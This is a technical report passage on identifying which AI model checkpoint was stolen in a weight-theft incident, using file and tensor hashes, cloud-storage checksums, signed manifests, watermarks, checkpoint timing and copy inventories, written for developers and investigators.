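The usual hash for this purpose is SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit value. It is a cryptographic hash, meaning that nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. Investigators can also ignore accidental matches, because among a billion different files, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 hash is less than one in 10^59.

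If a recovered file has the same hash as a file in the developer's records, the two almost certainly have the same content. This is evidence of a theft only if the developer has never published the file. If the hashes differ, investigators learn only that at least one bit is different. The two files may still contain the same model:

| Change to the copy | File hashes | Hashes of individual tensors |
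|---|---|---|
| Conversion to another format at the same precision | Different | Usually the same |
| Different order of tensors in the file | Different | The same |
| A note or step number added to the header | Different for that file | The same |
| Different shard boundaries | Different for most files | The same |
| Encryption or compression | Different | The same once investigators undo it |
| 16-bit weights stored as 32-bit numbers | Different | The same once investigators convert them back |

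These changes happen in ordinary work. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many safetensors files hold their tensors in alphabetical order instead of the base model's order. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one changed byte is enough to hide everything else that two files have in common.

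### Checksums in cloud storage

Cloud storage services compute checksums (short values for detecting errors) for the files they hold, so an old storage report may contain the checksum of a checkpoint that the developer has since deleted. But this checksum may not match a hash of the recovered file, even if the two files have identical content.

Amazon S3, a widely used storage service, gives every file a tag called an ETag. For a file uploaded in one piece with S3's standard encryption, the ETag is the file's MD5 hash, an older 128-bit type. Upload tools usually send large files in parts. For these uploads, S3 computes the MD5 hash of each part, joins the hashes, computes the MD5 hash of the result, and adds a dash and the number of parts, according to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*.

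The ETag therefore depends on the part size. A 4.63 GB shard of Llama 3.1 405B would have an ETag ending in "-553" if the tool used 8 MiB parts and "-277" if it used 16 MiB parts. The characters before the dash would differ too.

Investigators can work out the upload's part size from the tag and the file's size. If a 4.63 GB file has 553 parts, all equal except the last, 8 MiB is the only part size in whole MiB that fits. They can then cut the recovered file into 8 MiB parts and repeat S3's calculation. Classmethod's *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3* describes a test with parts of 8, 8 and 4 MiB. Neither S3's ETag nor its SHA-256 value matched a hash of the whole file, but the tester reproduced the SHA-256 value from the hashes of the three parts.

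As that test shows, SHA-256 has the same problem, because S3 also calculates it from the parts. The same is true of the new options in AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026). For uploads in parts, only CRC checksums give a single value for the whole file regardless of part size, because S3 can combine the parts' CRCs mathematically. If the uploader doesn't supply a checksum, S3 adds a 64-bit CRC.

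CRCs detect accidental damage but not forgery, since anyone can construct a file with a chosen CRC. Longer CRCs make accidental matches less likely. Among a million different files, about 116 pairs would share a 32-bit CRC. With 64 bits, the chance of even one such pair is about one in 37 million.

Copying a file in S3 can also change its checksum. If the original was uploaded in parts, S3 may treat the copy as a single piece and give it a different value, so identical copies in two buckets can look like different files. Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* explains that its MD5 checks don't cover files uploaded in chunks. VAST Data's *Handling Object ETags and the Content-MD5 header* describes tags that the system calculates from a file's metadata when a program writes the file over a network drive. These tags start with "48ed760a74" and can't be used to match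 content.

Developers can avoid these problems by having S3 compute a SHA-256 hash of each whole file. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content of stored datasets* (2025) announced an operation that does this without downloading the files. According to AWS's *Compute checksums*, the operation can take up to a week for archived files and does not work on files encrypted with customer-provided keys. Developers have to run it before deleting the checkpoint.

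### Tensor hashes and signed manifests

A hash of each tensor is more useful than a hash of each file, because it survives most changes of format and layout. For this to work, the developer has to hash whole tensors, not each GPU's piece, and always use the same number type, row order and names. For example, Hugging Face's conversion of Meta's Llama files rearranges the rows of the query and key matrices, which changes their hashes even though the model computes the same thing. In Llama 3.1 405B, this affects 252 of the 1,137 tensors, and the other 885 still match.

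Training software normally rounds the 32-bit master weights to 16 bits in a fixed way, so the developer can record hashes of both forms. Investigators who recover either form can then connect it to the other.

Tensor hashes take little storage or time. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for Llama 3.1 405B take up about 36 kB. Wang and colleagues' software processed tensors at 1,350 MB per second on one cloud machine. At that speed, the model's 812 GB of weights would take about ten minutes.

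The developer should record the hashes in a manifest and sign it digitally. Without a signature, an intruder with administrator rights could edit the manifest to hide which files they had taken or changed. The signature exposes any later edit, provided the intruder does not have the private key.

A standard format for this already exists. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that lists every file in a model's folder with its hash. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer worked on the format. It can cover configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as well as weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains its four layers:

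1. The manifest gives each file's path and hash, using SHA-256 or another hash called BLAKE2.
2. An in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, contains the manifest.
3. An envelope called DSSE combines the statement and its signature in one file.
4. A Sigstore bundle adds the material for checking the signature, such as a public key or certificate.

A developer can also record the signing in Sigstore's public log, with a timestamp that shows the manifest existed before the breach. A company with secret models may prefer a private log or its own keys, which the format also allows.

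The standard format hashes files, so a converted copy matches nothing in the manifest. Even a small change to the folder makes the whole check fail. When Red Hat's tester deleted the configuration file of a small IBM model, the tool reported a signature mismatch, although the weights were unchanged. Investigators should therefore compare a recovered folder with the manifest one file at a time. A developer can add tensor hashes by saving them in a text file in the folder before signing.

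### The 109 shards of Llama 3.1 405B

A match on one shard may not identify a version, as an update to one of Meta's models shows. In August 2024, Meta reduced the number of key-value heads in its 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct from 16 to 8. According to a commenter in the Hugging Face discussion of the change, the update left out four of the model's 109 shards, numbers 2 and 107 to 109, because the change did not affect them.

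The update to the 8-bit base model followed the same pattern. In *8-kv-heads*, ArthurZ uploaded new versions of 105 shards, all except those four. The page lists 210 lines added and 210 removed, two of each per shard. Hugging Face's version history represented each large file by a short text that included its SHA-256 hash and size, so both probably changed in all 105 shards.

The four exceptions make sense if Meta packed the tensors in the same order as in the 16-bit model. In that model, shard 2 contains only the first layer's attention output matrix and two of its feed-forward matrices. The last three shards probably contain the end of the last layer and the model's output matrix. None of these tensors depends on the number of key-value heads.

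An investigator who recovered shard 2 therefore could not tell whether it came from before or after the update, but one who recovered shard 3 could. File hashes also make the update look much larger than it was. The update changed only the key and value matrices, which make up about 2% of the bytes in the older 16-bit version but are spread across nearly all the files.

### How much related models share

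The same problem occurs whenever training leaves part of a model unchanged. If a developer freezes some layers during tuning, those layers are identical in the base model and every checkpoint of the tuning run, so a fragment from a frozen layer matches all of these models.

Merged adapters leave even more of the weights unchanged. An adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama 3.1 405B affects 9% of the parameters. If a developer merged twenty such adapters, each into its own full copy of the model, 91% of the weight bytes would be the same in all twenty copies. Small tensors can also stay the same for many training steps without being frozen, because 16-bit rounding hides small changes.

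Two studies of storage on Hugging Face measured how much public models have in common. Wang and colleagues, whose system is now known as ZipLLM, looked for exact duplicates in a random sample of 1,742 models totalling 20.16 TB:

| Unit compared | Average size | Share of bytes that were duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| File | 3,717 MB | 3.8% |
| Layer | 306 MB | 7.5% |
| Tensor | 41.6 MB | 11.1% |
| Chunk of a file | 0.085 MB | 12.1% |

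Hashing tensors found almost three times as many duplicate bytes as hashing files. Hashing chunks found slightly more than hashing tensors because a tuned model may have a few extra rows in its embedding table. The extra rows change the tensor's hash but leave most of its chunks the same.

Lan and colleagues, who built the later system TensorDex, examined 2,890 models from similar families. Of the models' 961,509 tensors, 741,689 were unique, so 23% were duplicates. Removing the duplicates reduced the total size by only 11%, from 44.86 to 40.11 TB, so they were smaller than the average tensor. A match on a large tensor is therefore better evidence than a match on a small one.

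Most tensors in these collections belonged to only one model, which suggests that a matching tensor can often identify a model. A developer's own storage could be very different. Successive checkpoints may share almost no tensors if its engineers tune every parameter, or nearly all of them if they freeze most layers. Quantized copies of one checkpoint can also overlap heavily. When Wang and colleagues removed duplicate tensors from a 191 GB public collection of quantized copies of the small model Gemma 2 9B, only 93 GB remained. Investigators should check how many candidates contain a matching tensor before they treat the match as identifying the stolen checkpoint.

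### Matching part of a file

Deleted files on a staging machine may survive only in part because new data has overwritten the rest. A developer can prepare for this by dividing each tensor into blocks and hashing each one. A 4 KiB block contains 2,048 weights at 16 bits, which is normally enough to distinguish two checkpoints unless the block is padding or training left it unchanged.

A recovered fragment may start in the middle of a block, but investigators can try every starting point. A fragment of at least 8,191 bytes from a single tensor must contain a complete 4 KiB block, so investigators hash the 4,096 possible stretches and look for each result in the list. Hashing this data, about 17 MB in total, takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

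Smaller blocks require longer lists of hashes. For Llama 3.1 405B, 4 KiB blocks require 198 million hashes, or 6.3 GB per checkpoint. With 1 MiB blocks, the list is only 25 MB, but investigators may need almost 2 MiB of contiguous data to find a complete block.

Hugging Face's storage system uses a different method called content-defined chunking. The software moves through a file and ends a chunk wherever the last few bytes meet a fixed condition. Because the content determines the boundaries, the same long run of weights produces mostly the same chunks wherever it is in a file. Wang and colleagues measured this method at only 52 MB per second. At that speed, processing Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four hours.

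If a candidate checkpoint still exists, investigators can search its files for a short run of bytes from the fragment instead of comparing block hashes. If the fragment is encrypted, neither method works without the key.

### When no hash matches

If a thief has tuned the stolen model slightly, the hash of every tensor that changed will be different, but investigators can still measure how similar the weights are. Wang and colleagues use "bit distance", the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights, which is zero for an exact copy. Tuning mostly changes the least significant bits, so a tuned model stays close to its base.

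With a threshold of 4 bits out of 16, the researchers correctly decided whether two models belonged to the same family in 93.5% of cases. That threshold is too coarse to identify a checkpoint, since even Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are separate releases, are only about 4 bits apart. Ranking the candidates by distance is more promising. Weights drift gradually during training, so the closest checkpoint is probably the one the thief started from. But the study did not test this on successive checkpoints of one run.

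*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models were trained from separate random weights. The researchers compared the real pair with simulated versions of each model that would have been equally likely under their assumptions about training. If the real pair is much more similar than the simulated ones, the two models probably have a common origin. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, and it still worked after long tuning.

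A second version of the test can identify which components two models share and can withstand deliberate attempts to disguise a model. For example, a thief might reorder the units inside a layer, which can change the tensor hashes without changing the model's answers. Both versions can connect a disguised model to a developer's model family. But all the checkpoints of one run started from the same random weights, so a positive result does not show which checkpoint the thief took.

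### Testing quantized fragments

If a fragment comes from a quantized copy that is not in the developer's records, investigators can quantize each candidate with the same recipe and compare the results with the fragment. Simple recipes such as MXFP4 always give the same output for the same input, so the right candidate should match exactly.

Rounding hides some small differences between checkpoints, but not all. If each weight changes by 0.0001 between two checkpoints and adjacent rounded values are 0.0156 apart, about one weight in 156 will cross a rounding boundary. A 4 KiB fragment in MXFP4 contains about 7,700 weights, so roughly 50 of them would differ. If the changes were a hundred times smaller, a fragment of this size would often match both checkpoints, and investigators would need a longer one.

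The test has several weaknesses:

- Some methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, adjust the weights using sample text. Without the same text and settings, investigators will not get the same values.
- Some software rounds randomly or transforms the weights before rounding.
- The thief may have tuned the model first, or quantized it twice.
- If the developer has deleted a candidate, nobody can quantize it again.

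If the recipe is slightly wrong, the right candidate may still have the fewest mismatches. Investigators should first test the recipe on a known model to see how many mismatches it produces. They should also check that the best candidate has clearly fewer mismatches than the next, since a frozen tensor will match several candidates equally well.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model library could save space by storing only the base model and the quantization settings, then producing the quantized files on request. A developer that recorded those settings could also run this test. Before deleting a checkpoint's weights, it could save hashes of the checkpoint in the common quantized formats.

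### Marks that differ from copy to copy

To tell identical copies apart by their content, the developer has to make them slightly different in advance. The simplest way is to write a different random string into the safetensors headers of each copy. This gives every copy its own file hashes without changing the weights, but converting the files to another format can remove the string.

Marks in the weights are harder to remove. Mistral has said that it watermarked the leaked Miqu model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) proposes a method, PPMoE, for developers that give the same model to many customers. Each customer gets a code, such as 31020501, with digits from 0 to 5. The developer trains one small adapter for each possible digit in each position, or 48 for an eight-digit code, then merges the eight that match a customer's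 code into the attention matrices of that customer's copy.

The adapters have little effect until a secret phrase appears in the prompt, which makes them steer the router towards a particular group of experts. The developer can read the code by entering each secret phrase and recording which experts the router chooses, or by comparing the attention weights with the adapters. If the developer can only send questions to the suspected copy, it can measure how the phrases change the probabilities of the next words.

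In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer in up to 100% of cases with access to the weights, and in at least 98.8% without it. They designed the codes so that customers can still be traced if a limited number of them average their copies together. The method assumes that the unmarked base model stays secret, but a thief who takes a checkpoint from training storage gets an unmarked copy.

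Even in a marked copy, most fragments may be useless for identifying which customer's copy they came from. PPMoE does not change the experts, which make up about 99% of the parameters in a model like Kimi K2.5, so a fragment from an expert would be the same in every customer's copy.

In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) watermark the embedding table. They adjust the values at 50 places so that multiplying them by a matrix calculated from the model's other weights gives almost zero, but only if the values are first put in a secret order that differs for each user. To test a recovered model, the developer compares the results for the secret orders with those for random orders.

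The researchers report that their mark survived quantization, tuning and the averaging of several copies. They tested only three models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the evidence for larger models is weak. Other marks may not survive rounding. *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a mark that works in the 32-bit model but is deliberately hidden in its 8-bit copy.

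A mark is more likely to survive quantization if it changes the weights by more than the rounding step, or if the tensors that contain it stay at 16 bits, as attention matrices and embedding tables often do. This should help both PPMoE and Guo and colleagues' method. But the embedding table of Llama 3.1 405B contains only 0.5% of the model's parameters, so a small fragment from a random part of the model would almost certainly not include a mark placed there.

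## Using time to tell checkpoints of one run apart

If investigators recover no part of the stolen files, they can't compare contents. The checkpoints of one run normally have the same size and layout, so investigators have to rely on dates to tell them apart. If the developer deletes most of its checkpoints within a day or two, only a handful may have been in storage when the transfer took place.

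### The rule for a direct copy

An intruder who copies a checkpoint straight out of storage can read only what is there, so all the reading must fall within the copy's existence window:

written ≤ first read, and deleted ≥ last read

If the intruder sends the files out while reading them, the outgoing transfer starts and ends at almost the same times as the reads.

If the intruder first copied the files to another location inside the network, the rule applies to that earlier copying, which investigators have to find in the storage logs. If they can't find it, they can rule out only checkpoints that the training software wrote after the transfer out of the network.

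Deletion dates also need checking because some storage systems keep deleted files for days, in a recycle bin or as older versions. An intruder with enough access rights can still read these files.

### How often developers save, and what they keep

Large training runs fail often. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Each failure destroys the work done since the last save, but saving also takes time. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* weighs the lost work against the saving time and estimates that the best interval between saves for Llama 3.1 405B was four minutes, with each save taking 2.5 seconds. The estimate does not show how often Meta actually saved. DeepSeek's software typically saves at a similar interval,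 every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper on the company's cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

Few developers could keep every checkpoint if they saved one every four minutes. Over 54 days, that would produce 19,440 checkpoints. At 5.68 TB each, the size of the 405B model's training state with a 16-bit copy of its weights, they would fill 110 petabytes.

Some developers do keep every checkpoint, usually with longer intervals. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes Amber, a fully open model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers divided the training data into 360 chunks of about 3.5 billion tokens, saved one checkpoint per chunk and published all 360. The cluster processed 582,400 tokens per second, so the saves were about 100 minutes apart. The Allen Institute for AI released hundreds of checkpoints of its first OLMo models at intervals of 1,000 steps, which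 *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) puts at about 4 billion tokens.

Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance also keeps all its checkpoint files so that engineers can trace problems later. Existence windows are much less useful for such a developer because they have a start but no end. If someone had copied an Amber checkpoint from a complete archive after training ended, all 360 checkpoints would have satisfied the rule.

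Investigators should take checkpoint dates from storage records rather than calculate them from the usual saving interval, because some checkpoints can fall outside that interval. For example, the released checkpoints of OLMo-1B include steps 117,850 and 561,250, neither of which is a multiple of 1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a run saves every 4 hours. It keeps the latest six checkpoints, plus one a day permanently. A transfer lasts from hour 100 to hour 109. By hour 100 the run has saved 25 checkpoints, but only nine of them still exist:

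| Checkpoint | Deleted | Existed throughout the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 24 | Never | Yes |
| Hour 48 | Never | Yes |
| Hour 72 | Never | Yes |
| Hour 80 | Hour 104 | No |
| Hour 84 | Hour 108 | No |
| Hour 88 | Hour 112 | Yes |
| Hour 92 | Hour 116 | Yes |
| Hour 96 | Never | Yes |
| Hour 100 | Hour 124 | Yes |

The save at hour 104 replaces the checkpoint from hour 80, and the save at hour 108 replaces the one from hour 84. Seven candidates remain. The two new checkpoints are not candidates because the run wrote them after the transfer had begun.

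A slow transfer rules out more checkpoints than a fast one. Sending the 812 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B in nine hours takes an average speed of 25 MB per second. At ten times that speed, the transfer would have ended before hour 101, and all nine checkpoints would have remained possible sources. At 25 MB per second, sending the model's 5.68 TB of training state would have taken 63 hours. In this run, checkpoints other than the daily ones exist for only 24 hours, so the source could only have been the checkpoint from hour 24, 48, 72 or 96.

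The rule assumes that the intruder got a complete checkpoint. Someone copying the hour-84 checkpoint at a steady speed would have had eight-ninths of it when the run deleted it at hour 108. If the byte total is about 11% short of a full checkpoint, investigators should put hour 84 back on the list and check the storage log for requests that failed at hour 108.

An internal copy would change the list of candidates. If the intruder had copied the files to a staging machine between hours 90 and 91, the candidates would be the checkpoints from hours 24, 48, 68, 72, 76, 80, 84 and 88. The checkpoints from hours 68 and 76 no longer existed when the outgoing transfer began.

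### Narrowing the list with a single read

One record of the intruder reading a file may be enough to choose among the seven checkpoints, because many developers put the training step in the file path. The checkpoints listed in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) include OLMo 2's `stage1-step19000-tokens80B` and Amber's `ckpt_040`.

A step number without a stage can be ambiguous. OLMo 3 was trained in three stages, and the step count restarted in each. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used a step 8,000 checkpoint from every stage. A step 8,000 checkpoint read during the first stage must have come from that stage, but one read after the third stage could have been any of the three that still existed.

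An access record can narrow down the candidates even if it doesn't include a file path. If the intruder's account made its first read at hour 98, the hour-100 checkpoint did not exist yet, so six candidates remain.

Some file systems also record when each file was last read. If the checkpoints from hours 24, 48 and 72 were last read before hour 100, only those from hours 88, 92, 96 and 100 remain as candidates. The last-read times of the stolen checkpoint's shards may also show a pattern left by the copying. If 191 shards were copied one after another over nine hours, these times would be just under three minutes apart. Opening the files could overwrite the times, so investigators should record them first.

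Last-read times can also wrongly rule out the checkpoint that was copied. To save work, Linux by default updates a file's last-read time only if the recorded time is more than a day old or earlier than the file's last change. If an evaluation job read the hour-88 checkpoint at hour 89 and the intruder read it at hour 101, the recorded time would still be hour 89. Amazon S3 doesn't keep last-read times, so investigators depend on request logs for checkpoints stored there.

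### Errors in the dates

Investigators usually get the start and end times of a transfer from a firewall and the dates of checkpoints from a storage system. If the two clocks disagree, or one log is in local time and the other in universal time, they may compare the wrong hours. In the example, if the transfer was logged an hour late, it actually ran from hour 99 to hour 108. That would rule out the hour-100 checkpoint and make the hour-84 checkpoint a candidate again, since the run deleted it just as the transfer ended.

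Investigators can measure the offset between two clocks by comparing the times both systems recorded for the same event, such as a large authorized download. They should then widen every existence window at both ends by any remaining uncertainty. An uncertainty of one hour would leave eight candidates in the example. If a run saves a checkpoint every five minutes, an error of a few minutes can lead investigators to the wrong one.

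A checkpoint also finishes saving to storage later than the training step it records. Maurya and colleagues describe an asynchronous method in which the software first copies the data from the GPUs to the server's main memory, then writes it to storage while training continues. ByteDance's earlier jobs took an average of 200 seconds to save a checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs. Investigators should therefore start the window when the checkpoint's last file was complete, unless they are considering theft from memory.

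Copying between sites causes longer delays. Suppose the developer mirrors its storage at a second site, where new files and deletions both arrive six hours late. If the intruder had copied from that site between hours 100 and 109, the candidates would again number seven, but they would be a different set: hours 24, 48, 72, 80, 84, 88 and 92. The checkpoints of hours 96 and 100 had not arrived when the transfer began, and those of hours 80 and 84 were still there when it ended. Investigators need to know which site the intruder copied from before they use the dates.

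A transfer can also take parts of more than one checkpoint. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every four hours, overwriting a folder called "latest" each time, and the intruder copies that folder from hour 100 to hour 109. At a steady speed, the first 85 of 191 shards would come from the hour-100 checkpoint, the next 85 from the hour-104 checkpoint and the last 21 from the hour-108 checkpoint. The total size and file count would look normal, but no single checkpoint would match all the shards.

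A mixture of shards from different checkpoints might still work, as Sun and colleagues' merged half-checkpoints did, because weights usually change little between nearby saves. An investigator who recovers shards from a slow transfer should therefore identify which checkpoint each shard came from.

### Routine transfers that look like theft

Developers move whole checkpoints between machines every day. ByteDance resharded checkpoints about 110 times a day for evaluation alone. With the company's older scripts, these jobs took ten minutes on average and each left a rearranged copy in storage, which in a log looks much like an intruder staging a checkpoint for theft.

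Reinforcement learning can produce even more traffic. Some servers generate answers with the current model, while others adjust the weights according to how good the answers are and send the new weights to the generating servers. If a developer sent new weights every ten minutes with Llama 3.1 405B, its network would carry 812 GB to each group of generating servers 144 times a day.

These weights often go directly from one server's memory to another's without being saved to storage. A version may exist for only a few minutes before the next update replaces it. If an intruder captures a version in transit, it may match no saved checkpoint, and its date can only place it between two saves.

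Investigators can use the developer's job records to explain most routine transfers. Each evaluation job should produce one read of a particular checkpoint, by a known account and from a known machine. An intruder using a stolen evaluation account would look legitimate in the storage log, but investigators could notice two complete reads when only one job was scheduled.

The age of the checkpoint is another clue. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after it appears, and access then drops sharply. In the worked example, a read of the hour-100 checkpoint at hour 101 could easily be routine, but a read of the hour-24 checkpoint at that time would need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, because engineers go back to older checkpoints when training goes wrong, such as when the loss suddenly jumps.

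### When size does depend on the step

Checkpoints of one run can differ in size if the developer changes how it saves them. Early in Amber's training, the code mistakenly saved the weights at 16 bits instead of 32, until Liu and colleagues corrected it during the run. A checkpoint would have been about 13.5 GB before the correction and 27.0 GB after it, so an investigator could have used a byte total to tell which part of the run a checkpoint came from.

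Size can change at every save if the developer stores differences between checkpoints. Researchers are still studying this method. *LayerCheck* (2026), for example, compares its own way of saving with LowDiff, which uses differences to write fewer bytes.

A common way to calculate a difference is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for its rough size and seven fraction bits for its exact value. For a weight that rises from 0.0898 to 0.0903, the calculation is:

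| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0 | 01111011 | 0111000 |
| Later checkpoint | 0 | 01111011 | 0111001 |
| Difference | 0 | 00000000 | 0000001 |

Each difference still takes 16 bits, so an uncompressed difference file is as large as a full checkpoint. But the file is mostly zeros, which compression software can replace with much shorter codes.

In *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, Heilper and Singer (2025) compressed the differences between four pairs of consecutive Amber checkpoints. They separated the exponents from the fractions and compressed each group with Huffman coding, which gives the shortest codes to the most common values. The exponents shrank to as little as 7% of their original size, but the fractions only to between 69% and 92%. For later checkpoints, the compressed difference was as small as about 5.1 GB, or 38% of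 the original 13.5 GB.

Differences between checkpoints probably shrink because the learning rate falls. Amber's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the run, so later steps moved the weights less and left more bits unchanged. *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in tuning ResNet-18, a small image model. Every parameter changed between checkpoints, but more and more bytes stayed the same, and the compression savings rose in steps that coincided with cuts in the learning rate.

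A difference file records which bits to flip but not their original values, so it can't be used as a model on its own. Anyone who wants the later checkpoint has to apply the difference to the earlier one, called its base. If the base is itself stored as a difference, they need its base too, and so on back to a full checkpoint. A developer can limit the length of these chains by saving a full checkpoint regularly. If every tenth save is a full checkpoint, the longest chain has nine differences.

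Investigators who conclude that someone took a difference file should therefore check other transfers for its base. A thief who has the base and the nine differences that follow it can reconstruct ten checkpoints. At the smallest size Heilper and Singer measured, ten Amber checkpoints would take up about 60 GB instead of 135 GB. The developer also has to keep each base for as long as any difference depends on it, which lengthens the base's existence window.

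Another option is to store each checkpoint as its difference from the latest full one, the base. Rebuilding a later checkpoint then requires only two files, but the differences tend to grow with distance from the base. Hershcovitch and colleagues tried this with Amber, OLMo and ResNet-18, using a new base every five or ten checkpoints. The differences were larger than those between neighbouring checkpoints, but still much smaller than separately compressed checkpoints. A file's size may therefore indicate how far it is from its base, but the same sizes can recur after every new base.

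Both studies were about saving space, and neither tested whether compressed size can identify a training step. Four pairs of Amber checkpoints are too few to show how steadily the size changes. Heilper and Singer also mention that differences can contain many zeros early in training, so an early and a late checkpoint might produce files of the same size.

The gaps between neighbouring files would be small. If the size of Amber's differences had fallen evenly from 100% to 38% over the whole run, each difference file would have been only about 23 MB smaller than the one before, which is less than half a percent of a 5.1 GB file. Investigators would need exact file sizes from a storage log to detect a gap that small. If the developer had also recorded the size of every difference file, investigators could look up the matching one without predicting sizes.

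## Why every copy must be on a list first

Investigators identify a stolen checkpoint by comparing the sizes, layouts, hashes and dates in the traces of the theft with those of each candidate they know about, and keeping the ones that fit. If the stolen copy isn't among the candidates, they will either find no match or settle on a wrong one.

If the stolen copy is not on the list, investigators could easily report the loss of the wrong model. Suppose a developer has listed the 16-bit weights of a model the size of Llama 4 Scout, at 218 GB, but not the 4-bit copy of its 405-billion-parameter model, at 228 GB. An intruder takes the 4-bit copy, and the firewall records 231 GB because network overhead adds about 1%. The closest entry on the list is the 218 GB copy, which would imply an overhead of 6%, high but not absurd.

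If a copy is not on the list, nobody examines whether the model was stolen from there. Investigators check access records only in the places they know about, and responders change credentials only there, so an intruder who used another place can return to it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, also warns that thieves can still steal a well-protected model if less secure copies exist elsewhere.

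### One checkpoint in five places

Suppose a developer has five identical 16-bit copies of its step-80,000 checkpoint. The table shows who read each copy in the week of a theft.

| Place | Complete reads | Explanation in the job records |
|---|---|---|
| Training team's bucket | 2 | Two export jobs |
| Evaluation team's bucket | 3 | Two evaluation jobs |
| Serving bucket on the first cloud | 40 | 40 server restarts |
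| Serving bucket on the second cloud | 25 | 25 server restarts |
| Backup | 0 | None needed |

Investigators recover a shard from a staging machine, and its hash matches the checkpoint's manifest. They know the checkpoint and the representation, but not which of the five copies the shard came from, because the hash is the same for all five. The records for each location show that someone read the evaluation team's copy three times when only two jobs needed it, so that copy is the likely source.

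If the evaluation team's bucket were missing from the inventory, investigators would check the other four places and find an explanation for every read. They might conclude that the logs were incomplete, or that the intruder had read the weights from a server's memory. They could spend days examining the serving machines while the intruder could still use the evaluation account.

Unlisted copies can also keep running after a company tries to withdraw a model. OpenAI found one such checkpoint still running after its July 2026 shutdown. It had little traffic, so a search that began with the busiest servers would have reached it last.

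### Where copies arise

RAND divides the places where a developer must protect its models into five environments. The table's examples of copies come from common ways of training and serving models.

| Environment | Usual copies | Copies that are easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Checkpoints in shared storage | Local disks, and replicas in memory |
| Research on trained models | Copies for tuning and experiments | A researcher's copy on a separate server |
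| Internal deployment | Models that staff and internal agents use | Old or unreleased versions that are still running |
| Public API deployment | Serving copies in several regions | Caches, container images and versions tuned for customers |
| On-premises deployment | A copy that another organization runs | That organization's backups and test machines |

A large training run holds many copies of its weights in memory. If each group of 128 GPUs in ByteDance's 8,960-GPU run had held one complete set of weights, the run would have held 70 sets at once. A search of only shared storage would miss these copies, as well as any on local disks, where the system in *FlashNext-RL* saves its training state.

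In reinforcement learning, a server that generates answers may miss an update if it loses its connection, and keep an old version of the weights in memory. The inventory therefore needs to record which version each group of servers loaded, which may be older than the one the training job sent out.

Evaluation copies deserve particular attention because they can be the most dangerous. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for evaluation teams to have access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version, which a developer has tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. An evaluation bucket may therefore hold a checkpoint that the developer would never put on a public server.

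Outside evaluators can create copies that the developer's own scans can't reach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Code, evaluators may get access through an API, an on-premise installation or dedicated hardware. API access leaves the weights where they are, but an installation on the evaluator's premises needs its own inventory entry and a record of its return or deletion.

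A developer that serves its model on several clouds needs model files in each one. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Different chips often work best with different number formats or tensor layouts, so engineers may convert one checkpoint into several sets of files with different hashes.

Many serving machines cache their own copy of the weights on a local disk so that they can restart quickly. Engineers sometimes also put the weights in a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The image store then has one copy, and each machine that has downloaded the image has another. These images are usually compressed, so investigators have to unpack them before comparing hashes.

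Backups can still hold a copy of a checkpoint long after an engineer has deleted the original. *Foundational Security Practices*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends encrypting weights at rest in databases, file systems and backups. Investigators should search all three for copies.

The list should include copies held by other companies. Mistral's Miqu leaked from a customer, and the October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI show that intruders also target companies that run models for others. In its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs and an approval process for deployments. These logs can help in an investigation, but the developer first has to know which partner held which checkpoint.

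### What an inventory entry should contain

The example below is an entry for an evaluation team's copy of a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Field | Example | What investigators use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and parent | Tuned checkpoint 12, from pretraining step 80,000 | Naming the model and finding related checkpoints |
| Representation | 16-bit weights, no training state | Calculating sizes in other formats and reproducing quantized copies |
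| Exact bytes | 811,706,777,600 of tensor data, plus 140 kB of headers | Matching a byte total |
| Shard list | 191 files, with the name and size of each | Matching file counts and layouts |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of each file and tensor | Matching recovered files and fragments |
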